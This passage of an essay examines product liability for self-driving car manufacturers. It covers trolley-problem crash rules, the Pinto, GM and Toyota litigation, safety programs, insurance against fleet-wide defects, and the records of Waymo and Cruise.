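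Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, and collaborators at Ford reached a similar rule by starting from traffic law. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) describes his view that a self-driving car should obey traffic laws unless it must break one to avoid a collision, such as by crossing a double yellow line to miss a bicycle when nothing is coming. If another road user runs a red light, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person "without dragging anybody else into it", and it does not count potential victims. Like Wu, Gerdes expects that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability.

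Staying in the lane also has legal risks, because the families of the five people can sue. If all five died and the award for each death were the same, staying in the lane would be cheaper only if each of their families were less than a fifth as likely to win as the woman's family. That seems plausible if the five ran out from behind a bus and the car braked as well as any car could, but much less so if they were on a crosswalk and the car's brakes failed. Gerdes's rule is also least helpful in the crosswalk case, because under it the car should resolve the conflict with whoever created it, and no other road user did.

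The comparison leaves out punitive damages. The Ford Pinto litigation suggests that jurors may be more willing to award them if they think a company planned a death. The ethics staff that Wu recommended to Johnston might write a memo that favors hitting the smaller number of people, and that memo could become the family's best evidence.

### Do these dilemmas matter?

Bryant Walker Smith told TechRepublic (2016) that the problem "has been dangerously hyped". Smith's article *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (Robohub, 2015) gives the reasons. Smith hopes that cars will very rarely have to choose among victims once they can reliably replace human drivers, because a careful car can avoid most such choices or stop quickly. A car also cannot determine exactly how many people are in the next vehicle or how badly a collision would hurt them. Smith would give cars general rules, such as slowing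 down, avoiding humans and staying in the lane, and accept that the rules sometimes fail. Smith thinks the more important question is how safe these cars must be before companies sell them.

Manufacturers mostly avoid discussing how a car should choose whom it hits. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) cites a 2021 review of their reports that found no mention of trolley problems, although the reports often discussed "edge cases". But one company, Nuro, said that a vehicle with no passengers could put people's safety ahead of its own contents. That choice is easy both legally and morally because it sacrifices only property.

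Gerdes accepts that companies are not programming trolley problems but points out that the car will still do something when a collision is unavoidable. A simple priority list can also produce the problem Wu describes. According to LexBlog, Google's car tried first to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and finally fixed objects. If such a car hit a sedan to miss a cyclist, the sedan's driver could make much the same claim as the woman's family.

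Keeling (2019) argues in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that trolley cases would be useful even if they never happened. No real gas is an ideal gas, but the ideal gas law still helps explain how real gases behave. Likewise, an artificial case can isolate what matters morally. In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd. A self-driving car could brake and let the motorcyclist hit the crowd, or accelerate into the motorcyclist and save everyone else. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks this demands too much, which suggests that killing someone is different from letting someone die.

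Keeling answers the objection that real crashes are uncertain by saying that a car weighing probabilities still needs some standard for which outcomes are worse. This seems right, but it does not make trolley cases usable as instructions for a car. Keeling concedes that each person's chance of survival will be unknown, and that engineers usually rely on neural networks instead of explicit rules. The use of neural networks may matter in court, because if nobody wrote a rule for choosing victims, the family will find it harder to prove that the manufacturer chose the woman deliberately. They can still argue that the design was defective.

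Smith is probably right that these crashes will be rare, and no US court appears to have decided a case like Wu's. Engineers therefore have good reason to work on other things first, but a manufacturer's lawyers have less reason to ignore the problem, because one rule in the software could apply to a whole fleet.

### Special legislation

Wu also concludes that only special legislation or regulation can effectively protect a manufacturer that programs an ethical choice. A state could declare that a car is not defective if it follows an approved rule for unavoidable collisions. A federal regulation might preempt state claims, as the airbag rules did in *Geier*. Either way, the woman's family could end up with nothing, unless the law also set up a fund like the federal one for people injured by vaccines.

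A law could also change what people think is right. In an experiment in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (Huang 2019), more people believed that a car was morally required to sacrifice its passenger when they heard that the law required it to minimize casualties without favoritism. If jurors respond the same way, such a statute might help manufacturers under the consumer-expectations test even if it doesn't grant them immunity.

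No US legislature or regulator appears to have adopted a rule of this kind. The federal policy of September 2016 raised the subject of ethical choices. An automakers' association responded that morality is subjective and that providing both moral and legal certainty may not be possible (Alston & Bird, 2017). The department's 2017 guidance omitted the subject. Of the bills pending in Congress, the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act could come closest to what Wu wants, but only if NHTSA wrote a standard for unavoidable collisions.

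Germany has gone further than the United States in regulating this choice. Since 2021, its road traffic act has required driverless cars to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable, and has forbidden them to weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age. The act does not specify whether a car may swerve toward one person to save five. The vehicle's keeper generally remains liable to the victim without proof of fault.

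## Large jury awards, safety programs and insurance

Without special legislation, manufacturers of self-driving cars face ordinary product liability suits. In the 2015 chapter, Wu argues that crippling suits could force some manufacturers out of the market and deter others from entering it. The public could then lose a technology that would save many more lives than it endangered.

The evidence for this was thin. At the 2012 Driverless Car Summit, where Wu spoke, the organizers asked the audience to name the chief obstacle to deploying self-driving cars, and the top answer was "legal issues". Wu concedes that the poll was unscientific. It also did not separate liability from the cost of complying with regulations, though Wu suspects that liability was the bigger worry. Wu also cites a Forbes column, as well as reports from Lloyd's of London and the University of Texas that listed product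 liability among the top obstacles. People in and around the industry were clearly worried, but Wu does not name a company that had left or stayed out because of liability.

### Why some juries award huge sums

Wu attributes the largest awards to jurors' anger at the defendant's conduct. Jurors cannot order a company to behave differently, so they send a message with money, usually through punitive damages like the $200 million in *Benavides*. Terrible injuries matter too, since jurors may see a disfigured plaintiff throughout the trial. A manufacturer can do little about sympathy once someone is hurt, but it controls its own conduct from the day it starts designing the car.

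A Texas jury awarded $253.5 million to Carol Ernst, whose husband died after taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx for eight months. Internal documents showed that Merck knew of a heart attack risk before it began selling the drug. An appeals court later overturned the verdict.

Wu's main example is the Ford Pinto. In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a freeway near San Bernardino, California, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. Wu credits appellate courts with giving Ford some relief, but according to the Court of Appeals of California's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals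 court upheld the reduced award.

In Wu's account, Ford knew that an $11 part would have prevented the fire. The company put a dollar value on the lives the part would save, found that the part would cost more, and left it out.

### How much of the Pinto story is true

The $11 figure comes from a Ford memo about fuel leaks in rollover tests, whereas the Galaxie hit Grimshaw's Pinto from behind. Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) reproduces the memo's calculation. Fitting 12.5 million cars and light trucks at $11 each would cost $137 million. It would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires, which Ford valued at $49.5 million in total, counting each death as $200,000.

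Gary Schwartz, whom the legal blog Overlawyered describes as a prominent product liability expert at UCLA, challenged the usual account of the Pinto in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) gives Schwartz's figures for the car's overall death rate, which was 8.7 percent below the subcompact average in 1975 and 4.7 percent below it in 1976. These rates are hard to reconcile with the Pinto's reputation as a deathtrap, which owes much to Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) and its estimate of 500 burn deaths. Federal investigators later identified 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires.

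The complaint about the fuel tank has better support. The Pinto's rate of deaths in rear-end crashes with fire was about 22 percent higher than that of comparable cars. That comparison is rough because it includes the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank in the rear, and later Pintos that Ford had modified.

The Court of Appeals of California also had better evidence than the rollover memo. In Ford's own tests, the tank had ruptured at 21 mph. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing program, testified that top management knew this and went ahead with the car to save money. The plaintiffs had a 1971 Ford report on how much the company would save by deferring fixes, which started at $1.80 a car. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe when a car the size of the Galaxie hit it at 34 to 38 mph. The Galaxie was going somewhere between 28 and 37 mph.

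Wu gives the wrong price and probably the wrong calculation, but his main point holds. The jury had good evidence that Ford knew about the danger and about cheap remedies but sold the car anyway.

A careful manufacturer should presumably apply the risk-utility test to its own designs before a jury does, but that analysis can be used against it in court. Gary Marchant, a law professor, and Rida Bazzi, a computing professor, both at Arizona State University, give an example in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020). In 1999 a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion, nearly all of it punitive damages, over a fuel tank fire. Jurors had seen a 26-year-old memo in which a young engineer argued on cost-benefit grounds against a safer tank, which would have cost $8.59 more per vehicle. There was no evidence that GM had ever used the memo.

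In experiments, mock jurors were more likely to award punitive damages when the company had done a cost-benefit analysis. They also awarded more when the analysis put a higher value on human life, so a company that took deaths more seriously could pay more in damages.

### Lives saved

At a robotics law conference in 2013, someone asked Wu whether companies would get into trouble for releasing cars that drove twice as well as humans but would, as the companies knew, kill some people. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), Wu replied that manufacturers would emphasize the lives they were saving. The commentator, Julie Martin, added that other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, had thrived despite similar risks.

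In its memo, Ford compared deaths with dollars. Wu's manufacturer compares deaths with a larger number of deaths, so it doesn't have to put a price on anyone's life. Jurors will probably find that comparison easier to accept.

But it doesn't answer the usual design claim. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over some distance, a self-driving fleet kills 50, and a $200 sensor in each car would have cut the deaths to 45. The manufacturer can truthfully say that it saved 50 lives. But a lawyer for one of the five people the sensor would have saved will ask why the company left it out, and the honest answer is probably that it cost $200. Ford could have told its jury that people were less likely to die in a Pinto than in the average subcompact, but that would not have excused the design of the Pinto's fuel tank.

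Stressing safety can also backfire. Marchant and Bazzi cite research on "betrayal aversion", people's tendency to react especially harshly when a product that is supposed to protect them causes harm. They advise manufacturers to say that their cars are safer overall but will sometimes make mistakes. That seems like good advice, although it would make the advertising less persuasive.

### Toyota and General Motors

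Wu also uses two more recent scandals to show how much a defect can cost. In both, most of the money went to things other than jury awards.

Toyota drivers reported that their cars sped up without warning. Federal investigators found no evidence that a design flaw was the cause, but a software expert, Michael Barr, later concluded that a malfunction had caused unintended acceleration in one of the cars. After Barr testified in an Oklahoma case, the jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

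Wu lists four much larger payments:

- $1.6 billion for owners' financial losses,
- $1.2 billion to resolve potential criminal charges,
- $65 million in fines, and
- $25.5 million to shareholders.

These come to about $2.89 billion, none of which was compensation for an injury. Wu suggests that the total could pass $4 billion if injury settlements exceeded $1 billion, but the settlements would have to exceed about $1.11 billion for that to happen.

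The ignition switches in some small GM cars could slip out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers knew about this. According to one internal email, a sturdier switch would cost 90 cents more and save only 10 to 15 cents in warranty claims. GM attributed at least 13 deaths to the switch at the time, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124. GM's recalls cost it nearly $4 billion in 2014, including an expected $400 million to $600 million for the fund. Most of the rest was for repairing cars. A self-driving car company could spend less on repairs because it can fix a software defect across its fleet without bringing each car into a workshop.

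### Wu's program for manufacturers

Wu recommends that manufacturers start preparing for lawsuits while designing the car. They would begin with a risk analysis, listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and harmful each problem is, and dealing with the worst first. If engineers find a weak lidar mounting this way, they can strengthen it before it fails on the road. After a crash, the analysis is evidence that the company looked for problems, but it can also be evidence that the company found one and did nothing, which is how the Pinto evidence hurt Ford. Wu suggests that designers imagine defending their decisions in court, but doesn't explain how to record a decision to leave out a safety feature because of its cost.

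Wu next advises manufacturers to do more than the law or industry practice requires. Extra testing may catch hazards that the minimum standard missed. It also helps at trial, because jurors suspect that industries set their own standards too low, and they expect a carmaker to know more about safety than an ordinary person. Here Wu relies on an article for defense lawyers that recommends explaining the testing and follow-up to jurors. This is plausible, but it is practitioners' advice, not an experimental result.

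Wu names four sets of standards and guidelines that a safety program can build on. ISO 31000 covers risk management in general, and the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association publishes guidelines for writing car software. IEC 61508 covers the safety of electronic systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Following them should prevent many malfunctions and make the safety program more credible in court, although Wu says this does not guarantee a win.

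The list has a gap because, as Marchant and Bazzi explain, ISO 26262 deals with component failures, and a self-driving car can hit a pedestrian even when every component works as designed. ISO was developing another standard, ISO 21448, for that problem. Marchant and Bazzi also report that some states, such as Arizona, bar punitive damages when a product complies with the relevant government standards. Private standards are only evidence, and a plaintiff can use them against a company that ignored them.

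The program also includes cooperation among manufacturers, who can write standards together, share what they learn about hazards and use their joint buying power to demand safer parts, as long as they stay within antitrust law. If one company's cars misread construction zones, the others can test for the same mistake before it hurts anyone. But a company that ignores a shared warning will look worse in court.

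Wu next recommends preparing for trial by hiring jury consultants, finding experts who can explain the technology to jurors, and joining groups in which defense lawyers share their work. This preparation prevents few crashes. Consultants may also be useful earlier if they tell managers which decisions would anger a jury.

Finally, Wu stresses the importance of keeping records. Jurors may dismiss an engineer's account of the safety program as self-serving if no documents from the time support it. Wu warns that destroying all design documents of a certain age may be as bad as keeping too many. But good records mostly help companies that made good decisions, and a lot of the damage to Ford, Merck and GM came from their internal documents.

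### Insurance

An insurance policy moves part of the risk to a company that can spread it over many customers. In return for a premium, the insurer pays for the manufacturer's defense and for settlements or judgments up to a limit. Suppose a manufacturer bears the first $1 million of any loss and has $10 million of coverage above that. If it loses a case for $8 million, it pays $1 million and the insurer pays $7 million. If it loses a case for $30 million, the insurer pays $10 million and the manufacturer pays the other $20 million.

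Wu does not mention that insurance often does not cover the awards that the safety program is meant to avoid. California and Florida, among other states, generally do not let a company insure against punitive damages for its own misconduct. A manufacturer that angers a jury there may have to pay those damages itself.

To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often claims will occur and how much each will cost, usually from past claims, but self-driving cars had none. *Risk, Product Liability Trends, Triggers, and Insurance in Commercial Aerial Robots*, a 2014 paper Wu wrote with Breyer, Dulo and others, describes the same problem for drones and uses mainly military accident data instead. For cars, Wu expected insurers to start from comparable products, such as conventional vehicles and mobile devices. They would first write policies tailored to each manufacturer. Later, more insurers would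 enter the market with standard policies, and premiums would fall.

Some of the missing data now exists. In December 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published a study of 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with the 78 and 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo helped write the study, and two injury claims is a tiny sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

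Insurers have offered standard policies first for driver assistance. In January 2026, Lemonade began offering Tesla owners about half the usual rate for miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a human must still supervise. Robotaxi companies arrange coverage for their own fleets. California requires each company that tests or deploys self-driving cars to have $5 million in coverage, through an insurance policy, a bond or proof of self-insurance. An ordinary driver there needs only $30,000 in coverage for injury to one person.

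### One defect in every car

Wu imagines regional centers that control all the self-driving cars in an area. Wu's worst case is a sudden defect that makes every self-driving car in a city like New York crash at once, which Wu thinks could easily cause more harm than the September 11 attacks.

A crash like this would be very hard to insure because insurers rely on losses being mostly independent. If each car in a fleet of 10,000 has a 1 percent chance per year of a crash that costs $50,000, the insurer expects 100 claims a year, or $5 million. If the crashes are independent, it will almost always receive between 70 and 130 claims, so it can set a premium with some confidence.

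Now suppose the only risk is a 1 percent chance per year of a defect that makes every car crash. The expected loss is still $5 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $500 million in a year when the defect occurs. Adding more cars with the same software makes the problem worse. An insurer can cap its total payout or buy reinsurance, but a cap leaves the manufacturer with the rest of the loss. The insurer and manufacturer may also dispute whether 10,000 crashes with one cause count as one event under the policy.

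The Waymo claims data is weak evidence about this risk, since a fleet can have an excellent record until the defect appears. Smaller shared failures have already happened. Besides the construction-zone recall, many Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco streets in December 2025 when a power cut darkened the traffic signals. They blocked traffic but did not crash, which suggests that a system that stops when it can't handle a situation is less dangerous than Wu's scenario. But stopping can be dangerous on a freeway, and it may not help if a hacker controls the brakes. Companies can reduce the risk by sending each update to a few cars first.

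### Did liability drive companies out?

Marchant and Bazzi conclude that manufacturers were right to worry. They expect plaintiffs to sue manufacturers even when someone else caused the crash, arguing that the self-driving car should have avoided it. In *Nilsson*, GM settled although the police blamed only the motorcyclist in their report. Jurors also tend to judge risks in hindsight and to fear unfamiliar technology. Marchant and Bazzi's example of vaccines is probably the best precedent for Wu's warning, because large awards discouraged new products until Congress set up a separate compensation system.

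*Driven to Safety* (2017), by the American Association for Justice, argues instead that litigation makes products safer and that courts have adapted to new technologies from automatic elevators to surgical robots. The association represents trial lawyers, so it has an interest in lawsuits. The association credits lawsuits with helping to make electronic stability control standard on new cars, after carmakers had reserved it for luxury models or sold it as an extra. A federal rule also required the technology from 2012, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

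So far the record favors the lawyers. Ford, Merck, Toyota and GM all survived the cases Wu describes. Waymo began selling rides near Phoenix in 2018. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week and had just raised $16 billion from investors who evidently did not think lawsuits would ruin it.

Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, fits Wu's warning less well than it first appears. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reportedly settled with her for $8 million to $12 million. That was more than the insurance California required, but very little compared with the $10 billion or more that GM had spent on Cruise.

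Losing its permit harmed Cruise far more. California suspended the permit three weeks after the crash and said that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report that left out the dragging. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Wu was right that a company's conduct can harm it more than the crash itself, but in this case most of the harm came from regulators, and no jury was involved.

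Waymo and Cruise both had rich parent companies, however, so their records can't show whether liability deters smaller companies. A start-up that could not get insurance, or that gave up after its lawyers estimated the cost of one bad verdict, would leave little evidence.
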